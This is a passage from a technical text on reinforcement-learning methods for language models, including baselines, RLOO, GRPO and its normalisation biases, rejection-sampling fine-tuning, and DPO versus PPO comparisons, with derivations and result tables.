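Without the baseline, the gradient estimate is correct on average but can be too noisy to be useful. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with a reward of 11 and B with a reward of 10. The policy has one parameter and currently chooses each answer half the time, so $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Sampling A gives a gradient estimate of 5.5, and sampling B gives −5. The average is 0.25, which is correct, but each estimate is at least twenty times too large in magnitude, and the one from B has the wrong sign.

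Now subtract 10.5 from both rewards. Sampling A gives $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and sampling B gives $-0.5\times-0.5=0.25$. Each sample now yields the exact gradient.

The subtraction is safe because the probabilities of all answers sum to one whatever the parameters are. For any baseline $b$ that is the same for every answer,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi(y|x)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y|x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

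The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled answer. In the extreme case, if each answer's baseline were its own reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

The simplest baseline is a running average of all rewards so far, which Ahmadian and colleagues used in their plain REINFORCE runs. This baseline is the same for easy and hard prompts. If rewards average 0.5, nearly every answer to an easy prompt gets a positive advantage and nearly every answer to a hard prompt gets a negative one. These differences between prompts add noise. A better baseline is the expected reward for each prompt, which PPO estimates with a critic.

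### What a critic adds

A critic's predictions can be subtracted from the reward as a baseline or used in place of the reward, and only the second use introduces bias. The prediction before a given token depends only on the text up to that point, so the same proof, applied token by token, shows that subtracting it leaves the average gradient correct. A badly trained critic used this way only adds noise. With $\lambda$ below 1, however, PPO also uses later predictions in place of the actual reward. If the critic wrongly predicts a high reward after a polite opening, then at $\lambda=0$ the updates favor polite openings whether or not the finished answers score any better.

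Lowering $\lambda$ in PPO makes the advantage estimate less noisy but more biased. The reduction in noise matters less for a fluent language model than for an untrained robot. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 1 towards 0, the reward fell with each reduction.

At $\lambda=1$, only the harmless use remains, and one can ask how much is lost by treating the whole answer as a single action. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so

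$$R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)=\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

When the whole response is treated as one action, the gradient of each token's log-probability is multiplied by the response's reward, $R$. A token-by-token method multiplies each token's gradient by the reward that comes after it. If the only reward arrives at the end, that is also $R$, so the two methods' gradients are identical term by term.

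The KL penalty creates a small difference between the whole-answer and token-level methods because it applies to each token separately. Only the whole-answer method includes penalties on earlier text when weighting a token's gradient. Those penalties depend only on the earlier text, so by the baseline argument they affect the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average. The whole-answer method also can't change the baseline partway through an answer.

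### RLOO: the other answers as a baseline

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) estimates a prompt's expected reward by sampling $k$ answers and giving each one the average reward of the others as its baseline. Wouter Kool and colleagues published the estimator in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to RLHF:

$$\nabla J\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i|x)$$

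The model samples the answers independently, so the other answers' rewards do not depend on answer $i$, and the gradient estimate stays unbiased. Each answer is both a training example and part of the baseline for the other answers.

A small group of answers is enough for a decent baseline. If rewards for a prompt have variance $s^2$, an average of $k-1$ of them has variance $s^2/(k-1)$, so the advantage has $k/(k-1)$ times the variance it would have with a perfect baseline. That factor is 2 for two answers and 1.33 for four, the group sizes Ahmadian and colleagues used, and 1.14 for eight.

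### GRPO

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They started from PPO and removed its critic because it was about as large as the policy, and because it was hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one.

DeepSeekMath notes that a group average suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Those comparisons determine only the differences between those answers' scores, so a reward model may arbitrarily rate all the answers to one prompt high and all the answers to another low. Subtracting the group average removes this offset, which a critic would have to learn.

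One round of GRPO works as follows. The current model writes $G$ answers to each question in a batch, and the reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer receives that advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The trainer then takes one or more gradient steps to raise

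$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens, $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. The clipped part is unchanged from PPO.

For DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, of up to 1,024 tokens each, and set $\beta=0.04$. They updated the policy only once after each round of sampling, so the old and new policies were the same when the gradient was computed, every ratio equalled 1, and clipping had no effect. In that run, GRPO amounted to REINFORCE with a normalised group baseline and a KL term. Clipping matters when trainers take several steps on each batch, and Lambert gives one to four steps as common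 practice.

Shao and colleagues also described an iterative version of GRPO. After each stage, they continued to train the reward model on fresh answers from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data. They also made the current policy the new reference model, so the KL term limits drift within a stage but not over the whole run.

### The KL term in the loss

InstructGPT and RLOO charge the KL penalty to the reward, so it passes through the advantage. GRPO subtracts it separately, which keeps the advantages simple. For each sampled token, with $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, the estimate is

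$$D=u-\log u-1$$

$D$ is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If training has doubled the probability, $u=0.5$ and $D=0.19$. If training has halved it, $u=2$ and $D=0.31$. The plain log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is 0.69 in the first case and −0.69 in the second. Over tokens sampled from the policy, both $D$ and the log-ratio average to the KL divergence, because $u$ averages to 1.

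Training uses the gradient of this estimate, though, and the gradient does not have the same property. With the sampled token held fixed, the gradient of $D$ is $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi$. Its average over the policy's tokens is $-\sum\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\nabla\log\pi$, which is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. The two penalties are nearly equal while the policy stays close to the reference model. When the policy is further away, the swapped penalty is larger if it has stopped using the reference model's usual tokens and smaller if it has started using new ones. GRPO in this form therefore does not train toward exactly the policy that solves the original RLHF objective.

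### Eight answers, two of them correct

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question eight times, and a checker gives a reward of 1 to the two correct answers and 0 to the six wrong ones. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. In RLOO, the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other seven, which is 1/7 for a correct answer and 2/7 for a wrong one.

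| Method | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In every row, a correct answer's advantage is three times the size of a wrong one's, so for this question the three rules differ only in how hard they push. (A program that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator gets +1.62 and −0.54 for GRPO.)

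RLOO's advantages are 8/7 times those in the first row. The general factor follows from writing the sum of the other rewards as the total minus $r_i$:

$$r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)$$

Although a baseline should not depend on the sampled answer, including that answer in the group average only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which a higher learning rate can offset. GRPO without division by the standard deviation is therefore RLOO up to a constant factor. The division multiplies advantages by 2.3 in this example, by 2 when four answers out of eight are correct, and by 3 when only one is. Because this multiplier varies between questions, no single learning rate can offset it.

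### Groups with equal rewards

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero. GRPO's formula then divides zero by zero, which programs avoid by adding a tiny number to the denominator. The group then affects the model only through the KL term.

Groups are often unanimous, with every answer correct or every answer wrong. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is unanimous with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% at $p=0.5$ but 66% at $p=0.05$. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, which records an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on each of 215,608 problems. They found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, as would 17% of groups of 64. For 11%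 of the problems, the model's 64 recorded attempts were all correct or all wrong.

Some trainers discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and sample replacements, so the remaining groups are no longer a representative sample of the model's answers. When a question has a 5% success rate, only a third of the groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, and the average success rate in those groups is 15%, which overstates how well the model does. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this biases the advantages by an amount that depends on difficulty, giving too little credit to correct answers to hard questions, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. The damage is limited, at least without the division, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the policy gradient. The average update for each question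 keeps its direction, and only the relative weight of the questions changes.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified two biases in GRPO that come from divisions in its formula. One comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

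Bay and Yearick worked out exactly how dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes the update when rewards are right-or-wrong, leaving aside length, clipping and the KL term. The update for a question is the average gradient of its correct answers minus that of its wrong answers, and this difference is multiplied by the standard deviation with the division or by the variance without it.

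| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO advantage of a correct answer | Update multiplier with division | Update multiplier without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*What Broke & Why* warns that GRPO's formula pushes hardest on questions that are almost decided. If one answer in a group of eight differs from the rest, that answer does get a large advantage, 2.65, but the group as a whole still moves the model less than an evenly split group does. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the difference. Without the division, the evenly split group's multiplier is 2.3 times as large as the other group's, and with it, 1.5 times.

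With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate $p$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work by Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Raising a question's success rate from 5% to 6% then counts more than twice as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. On Big-Math, questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total update when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and 13.9% when it doesn't. With groups of eight, the difference is much smaller, 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it, because in many groups at the extremes all eight answers receive the same reward.

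Dividing by the standard deviation is a bias if the goal is average accuracy, the standard Liu and colleagues apply. But Lambert points out that a hard question with one correct answer among many failures may be the most valuable kind, and removing the division reduces its weight. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 questions, with groups of eight answers and a separate parameter for each question. The success rate on the hardest quarter reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation is weak evidence about language models, in which questions share parameters. Part of the gap may also come from step size, because updates without the division are at most half as large at the same learning rate.

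Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise when the rewards come from a reward model, as they did in DeepSeekMath. Eight answers with scores between 2.00 and 2.01 get advantages as large as eight answers with scores spread from 0 to 3, so a difference that the reward model cannot reliably measure moves the policy as much as a clear one.

### Dividing by answer length

The second bias comes from the factor $1/|y_i|$, which averages over the tokens of each answer. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 200 tokens and the other 1,000, the log-probability of each token is weighted by −0.0029 in the short answer and by −0.00058, a fifth as much, in the long one. Training therefore favors long answers among the wrong ones, and short answers among the correct ones because their tokens get a larger push upwards.

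The point mattered because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek produced by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many readers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's formula accounts for part of the growth. In their own runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose, whether or not they applied the correction, but with uncorrected GRPO the answers kept growing after the reward gains had slowed.

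The mistake predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, and all of them divided by answer length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where programs pack text into fixed-length blocks. Dividing by length there only rescales the loss by a constant, but answers in reinforcement learning vary in length.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the answer's length. The result is PPO's clipped objective with RLOO's advantages, up to a constant factor. If there is only one update per batch, the clipping has no effect, and if the KL term is also absent, the method is RLOO.

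### Memory and sampling

In the 7-billion-parameter example, GRPO needs 140 GB, compared with 252 GB for PPO. Replacing the reward model with an answer checker, which takes almost no memory, reduces GRPO's total to 126 GB, the same as DPO's.

Liu and colleagues go further and drop the KL term. This penalty keeps the policy within the range where a reward model's scores are meaningful, but the scores of a program that compares final answers don't depend on staying within such a range. Without the KL term, training needs no reference model, which reduces memory use to 112 GB, the same as supervised fine-tuning. These figures exclude the memory needed to generate the answers.

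Removing the critic saves computation, but generating a group of answers for each question adds computation back. At DeepSeekMath's settings, one question can require 65,536 tokens of sampled text. Eight answers are enough for a good baseline, bringing the noise within 14% of the ideal. Larger groups are needed because correct answers to hard questions are rare. Bay and Yearick calculated that for GRPO's average update to reach 95% of the size it would have with an unlimited group, it needs 11 answers at a success rate of 50% and 69 at 5%. With a fixed group size, GRPO therefore samples more answers than necessary for questions of medium difficulty and too few for the hardest.

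### The same credit for every token

Without a critic, all tokens in an answer share one advantage. Suppose a 1,000-token solution is sound until an arithmetic slip at token 600 makes the final answer wrong. RLOO and GRPO lower the probability of the 599 good tokens as well as the bad one. An accurate critic's estimate of expected reward would drop sharply at the slip, and with a low $\lambda$ PPO would assign most of the penalty there. RLOO and GRPO also reinforce a faulty step when the solution still reaches the right answer.

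These errors cancel over many samples, because steps that don't affect the result appear in both right and wrong answers. The updates to those steps average to zero, leaving the updates to decisive steps. Longer answers tend to need more samples, because they contain more irrelevant tokens for each decisive one.

Shao and colleagues described a version of GRPO that gives different credit to different steps. A reward model scores each step of a solution, the trainer normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. This version still needs no critic, but it needs a reward model that can score unfinished solutions, and training one raises much the same difficulty as training a critic.

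Most developers have accepted the coarser credit assignment. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, found that methods without a critic dominate current practice and that nearly all methods assign credit from the full reward of a finished answer. It lists techniques that researchers have hardly explored for language models, including assigning credit from learned predictions and training a critic on answers from older versions of the model. It also notes that some argue for critics in tasks with long chains of actions.

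## How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works and how it relates to reinforcement learning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can improve a model through supervised fine-tuning alone, using the model's own best answers as examples. The model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the trainer keeps the best answer or all the correct ones. The model then trains on the kept answers with the ordinary next-token loss, and the process can repeat. Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all trained with some form of this method.

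Sampling, scoring and training happen one after another, so the networks don't have to be in memory at the same time. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RAFT* that their version loads one network at a time, while PPO loads four. Peak memory for the 7-billion-parameter example is therefore 112 GB, the same as for supervised fine-tuning. The drawback is that many samples are wasted, since a trainer who keeps only the best of eight answers discards the other seven.

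### Who writes the answers and which model trains on them

The loop is older than chat models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used it, under the name expert iteration, to teach a network the board game Hex. A slow search that simulated 10,000 games per move found strong moves, a fast network learned to imitate them, and the network then guided the next search. In language models, sampling several answers and filtering them replaces the search.

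*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to written reasoning with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The model made one attempt at each question, always using the most likely next token, and the team kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. To avoid overfitting, the team went back to the original pretrained model each round and trained it on the newest examples. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. RAFT instead samples several answers, keeps the one with the highest reward, and continues training the current model.

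*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reduced the loop to a single pass, called RFT. A fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The team removed wrong and duplicate solutions, then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the remaining ones together with the human-written solutions.

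When fine-tuning is repeated over several rounds, the model each round starts from affects how well the skill transfers. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 models over several rounds, starting from the base model each time, and named this version ReST-EM. Starting from the previous round's model instead gave similar scores on the kind of programming problem used in training, but substantially lower scores on a separate programming test.

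| Version | Who writes the answers | Model that trains on them | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | a search guided by the latest network | a new network | many |
| STaR | the latest model, one attempt each | the pretrained model | until gains stop |
| RAFT | the latest model, several attempts | the latest model | until the reward stops rising |
| RFT | a fine-tuned model | the pretrained model | one |
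| ReST-EM | the latest model, several attempts | the pretrained model | a few |
| Online RFT | the policy as it currently is | the same policy | continuous |

Papers use the names inconsistently. DeepSeekMath, which introduced the online form, describes RFT as further training of the fine-tuned model. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) applies the term even when a stronger model such as GPT-4 writes the answers. Training on another model's answers is distillation, and it can work better. Singh and colleagues found that a small PaLM 2 model improved more when trained on a larger one's solutions than on its own. But the connection to reinforcement learning holds only when the answers come from the model being trained.

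### The update with rewards of 0 and 1

REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the answer's reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient, leaving the ordinary next-token gradient on the correct ones. Zelikman and colleagues pointed this out in 2022.

In the earlier example with two correct answers out of eight, rejection sampling gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0, while RLOO gave them +0.86 and −0.29. On average, the two rules produce the same gradient, because a baseline changes only the noise. So for a single step on fresh answers, ignoring the wrong ones makes the gradient estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

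Rejection-sampling fine-tuning matches REINFORCE for only one gradient step. After that, the policy differs from the model that generated the answers, and plain fine-tuning doesn't correct for the difference. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) therefore adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT and calls the result RAFT++.

The match also depends on how the trainer averages. REINFORCE divides by the number of samples, so each correct answer in the example counts for 1/8. Averaging over the correct answers alone makes each count for 1/2. For one question this only changes the step size, but across questions it changes the goal. Under the first rule, a question with one correct answer in eight has a total weight of 1/8 and a question with four has 1/2, while under the second rule both have a weight of 1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026)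 proves that the goal under the first rule is to raise the average success rate $p$, while the goal under the second approaches raising the average of $\log p$ as the number of samples grows.

When the goal is to maximize $\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate on a question, a small gain at a 5% success rate counts ten times as much as the same gain at 50%. Under GRPO with large groups, it counts 2.3 times as much. With eight samples per question, the factor for $\log p$ falls from ten to 3.4, because two thirds of the groups for the harder question contain no correct answer.

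The number of correct answers kept per question therefore determines the training objective. Keeping all of them follows the first rule, and keeping only one follows the second. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and kept at most ten, which falls between the two.

### Repeated rounds as expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation is a standard way of fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the reasoning: the trainer knows the right final answer but not which text should lead to it. The aim is to raise $\log p_t(x)$, where $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi_t$ answers prompt $x$ correctly. Each round has two steps:

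$$q_t(y|x)=\frac{\pi_t(y|x)\,r(x,y)}{p_t(x)},\qquad \pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_t}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

The expectation step removes the wrong answers from the policy's distribution and rescales the rest to give $q_t$. The maximisation step fits the model to $q_t$ through supervised fine-tuning. Listing every correct text is impossible, but sampling from the policy and discarding the wrong answers gives exact samples from $q_t$. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is rejection sampling in the statistical sense, whereas many papers on language models use the term for picking the best of several answers.

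If both steps are exact, no round can lower the objective. A policy that could represent any distribution would reach 100% accuracy on its training questions after one round, since $q_t$ contains only correct answers. Real models share parameters across questions and see only a sample of $q_t$, so later rounds can still help, partly by producing the first correct solutions to harder questions.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no KL penalty by default, but stopping early has a similar effect. Reward-weighted regression, an older method from robotics, illustrates this. It weights each answer by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, instead of filtering. After $n$ exact rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{nr}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the optimal RLHF policy from the derivation of DPO, with a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta=1/n$, so stopping after two rounds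 corresponds to a penalty of 0.5 and stopping after ten corresponds to 0.1.

More rounds don't guarantee better results on new questions. In the PaLM 2 experiments, training accuracy rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy in mathematics improved little after the first round, and in programming it fell in the second. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had only 2,342 programming problems. A single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3% on the mathematics test, compared with 41.9% after three rounds. This gap is weak evidence that repeating rounds helps, since results may vary between runs. In another test, accuracy dipped when they doubled the number of questions, and they suggested that such variation might be the cause.

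### One gradient for six methods

In DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues wrote supervised fine-tuning, both forms of RFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO as a single gradient:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}w(x,y,t)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Every method changes the log-probability of some tokens. They differ in where the answers $\mathcal{D}$ come from, which reward they use, and how they compute the weight $w$ from that reward.

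| Method | Source of answers | Reward | Weight of a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | people's chosen examples | none | 1 |
| RFT | the fine-tuned starting model | answer check | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| Online RFT | the current policy | answer check | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | pairs from the starting model | preference or answer check | positive if preferred, negative if rejected, larger when the implicit reward has the order wrong |
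| PPO | the current policy | reward model | advantage from the critic |
| GRPO | the current policy | reward model | group advantage plus a KL term |

The formula explains how researchers could remove so many parts without starting over. A critic, for example, affects the policy only through $w$, so anything that supplies a reasonable weight can replace it. The formula also suggests experiments that change one part at a time. RFT and online RFT differ only in the source of the answers, and Shao and colleagues found that online RFT pulled ahead late in training, once the policy had moved away from its starting point. They credited GRPO's advantage over online RFT to its graded and negative weights, but GRPO also used a reward model where online RFT used an answer check, so the weights may not account for all of it.

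Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning share a formula but differ in important ways that it does not show. Training on a fixed $\mathcal{D}$ has a fixed target and ends when the policy matches the data as well as it can, whereas the target moves at every step when the answers come from the current policy. The two methods also respond very differently to unfamiliar text. *GFT* (2026) shows this by rewriting supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning on the model's own samples. The rewriting requires dividing by the policy's probability of the example, so a human-written answer that the model would produce once in a million attempts has a weight of a million.

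The rows for PPO and GRPO also assume one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. The factor $1/|y|$ applies to every method, even though Liu and colleagues identified this division by length as a bias in GRPO.

### Questions the model cannot yet solve

A question produces no training examples until the model solves it. At a 5% success rate, eight attempts yield 0.4 correct answers on average. At a 90% success rate, they yield 7.2, or 18 times as many, so the training set fills up with problems the model has nearly mastered. Capping the number of solutions per question reduces the imbalance. Yao and colleagues instead gave more attempts to questions where extra samples would most reduce the noise in the gradient, and reported that training converged two to four times as fast.

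STaR offered another remedy, called rationalization. When the model failed a question, Zelikman and colleagues showed it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as if it had received no hint. This sped up learning in arithmetic. But Singh and colleagues found in early tests that rationalization produced many more solutions with faulty reasoning and a correct final answer, which a checker that compares only final answers accepts. Yao and colleagues saw the same problem.

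Discarding failures can also be an advantage. When all eight answers are wrong, REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for each lowers the probability of all eight without indicating what should replace them. Xiong and colleagues found that such groups significantly harmed their REINFORCE runs.

### Loss of variety

Training only on successes makes the model repeat whatever it happened to sample. Suppose it has two equally good ways to solve a problem and uses each half the time. Eight correct samples usually won't split evenly between the two, and a model that fits them exactly will copy the imbalance. On average, the chance that two new answers use different methods falls by an eighth each round, so it roughly halves after five rounds. Real models don't fit a sample exactly, so these figures are only an illustration. GRPO doesn't copy the imbalance in this case, because when all eight answers in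 a group are correct, each has zero advantage.

Xiong and colleagues observed the pattern in mathematics training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, but the randomness of its answers dropped quickly, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it.

Strong models can produce solutions with too little variety from the start. The 33-billion-parameter model that Yuan and colleagues tested solved each training question 89 times in 100 attempts on average, but with fewer than three distinct calculations. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded only 53 times but found more than five. RFT improved the smaller model by about six points but didn't improve the larger one. The larger model improved when it trained on solutions pooled from smaller models.

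A few rounds of fine-tuning don't necessarily reduce the variety of a model's solutions much, however. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM made the larger PaLM 2 model more likely to solve a problem at least once, at every number of attempts they tested. If variety had collapsed, the model should have done worse than before when given many attempts.

### When the scorer picks the wrong winner

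Dong and colleagues expected RAFT to resist errors in the reward model because it uses only the ranking of answers. Ranking does protect against errors that rescale or shift every score, since doubling each score or adding 10 to it leaves the same winner. Random errors can still change the order.

Suppose one answer deserves a score of 1 and another 0, and the reward model adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The worse answer then scores higher 24% of the time, or 41% if the standard deviation is 3. RAFT trains on the higher-scoring answer with full weight, however small the gap. The average weight of the better answer minus that of the worse one therefore falls from 1 without noise to 0.52 at a standard deviation of 1 and 0.19 at 3. RLOO uses the size of the gap between the scores, which still averages 1 because the noise averages to zero. Its individual updates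 become noisier but remain correct on average.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested this by adding noise to a reward model's scores. At the two higher of three noise levels, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's. With higher KL penalties, RAFT also earned less reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference model. A strong KL penalty changes the ranking because an answer can rank first by staying close to the reference model.

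## Controlled comparisons on human preference data

The derivations show which parts of the pipeline can be removed without changing the goal, but not which method gets closest to that goal in a run of ordinary length on imperfect data. To find out, researchers train one starting model in several ways and compare win rates, meaning how often a judge, nearly always another language model, prefers a model's answer to a fixed comparison answer. In two sets of experiments, from 2023 and early 2024, PPO seemed unnecessary. PPO did better in other experiments soon after, and by 2025 much of the disagreement seemed to have been about where the training answers came from.

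### DPO against PPO in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the team could plot each run's reward against its drift from the reference model. The classifier also labelled the preference pairs, six for each of 25,000 openings. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of drift, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a reward model's estimates.

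That last detail is odd because the two methods optimise the same objective, and there is a highest reward that a policy can earn at any given drift. If PPO is given the true reward and still lands below DPO's curve, it has failed to optimise a quantity that could be measured exactly. Either PPO is hard to optimise or this PPO was poorly set up, and the experiment doesn't show which. The team did try to make PPO work well, running both an off-the-shelf program and a modified version with normalised rewards and further tuning.

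The second task was summarising Reddit posts, starting from a public fine-tuned version of GPT-J. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to the base model's level, while DPO's declined much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%. DPO achieved these results even though the people who labelled the pairs had read summaries from a different, though similar, model.

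A four-point gap is small. By the Bradley-Terry formula, win rates of 61% and 57% against the same opponent imply that DPO should beat PPO head to head 54% of the time. When GPT-4 compared them directly, DPO's win rate was also 54% with one prompt, but 47% with another. The 54% came from a prompt with precision and conciseness as criteria. With the other prompt, GPT-4 judged only which summary better covered the important points, and it favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

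About two dozen volunteers, mostly Stanford students, preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. Most pairs had two judges, who agreed only 65% of the time. Adjusting for the pairs judged twice gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 65%, so readers probably did prefer DPO, though perhaps only slightly. The volunteers also preferred summaries from the plain fine-tuned model, PPO's starting point, to PPO's 43% of the time. This PPO run had therefore improved only modestly on that model, which made it a weak baseline.

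For the third task, dialogue, the team did not train a PPO model. They used Pythia-2.8B and 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had released, with labels for helpful and harmless answers. They tried a public PPO model trained on the same data but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base version of Pythia-2.8B. They instead compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling, which draws 128 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better. The substitution is reasonable because both PPO and best-of-128 sampling optimize for the same reward, but nobody had yet compared DPO with a working PPO chat model.

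### Switching off PPO's parts

Ahmadian and colleagues, mostly at Cohere, kept reinforcement learning and removed components of PPO one at a time. They trained Pythia-6.9B on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues, and Llama-7B on the dialogues only.

Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and when the team turned it off, training went as well as before or slightly better. They then also removed the probability ratio and set $\lambda$ to 1, which leaves a plain policy gradient with a critic as its baseline, and again nothing got worse. To support their view that updates that ruin the model are rare at this stage, they measured how concentrated the Llama model's next-token probabilities were. After the first token of an answer, the model put about 60% of its probability on the single likeliest next token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary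 of 32,000.

All the runs took only two gradient steps per batch, however, which left clipping little to do.

For the final comparison, GPT-4 judged answers to 1,000 test prompts. It compared each summary with a reference summary, and each dialogue answer with the one people had preferred in the original data.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Tokens per answer, Llama |
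|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RAFT, 4 answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| RAFT, 2 answers | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Plain policy gradient with a critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

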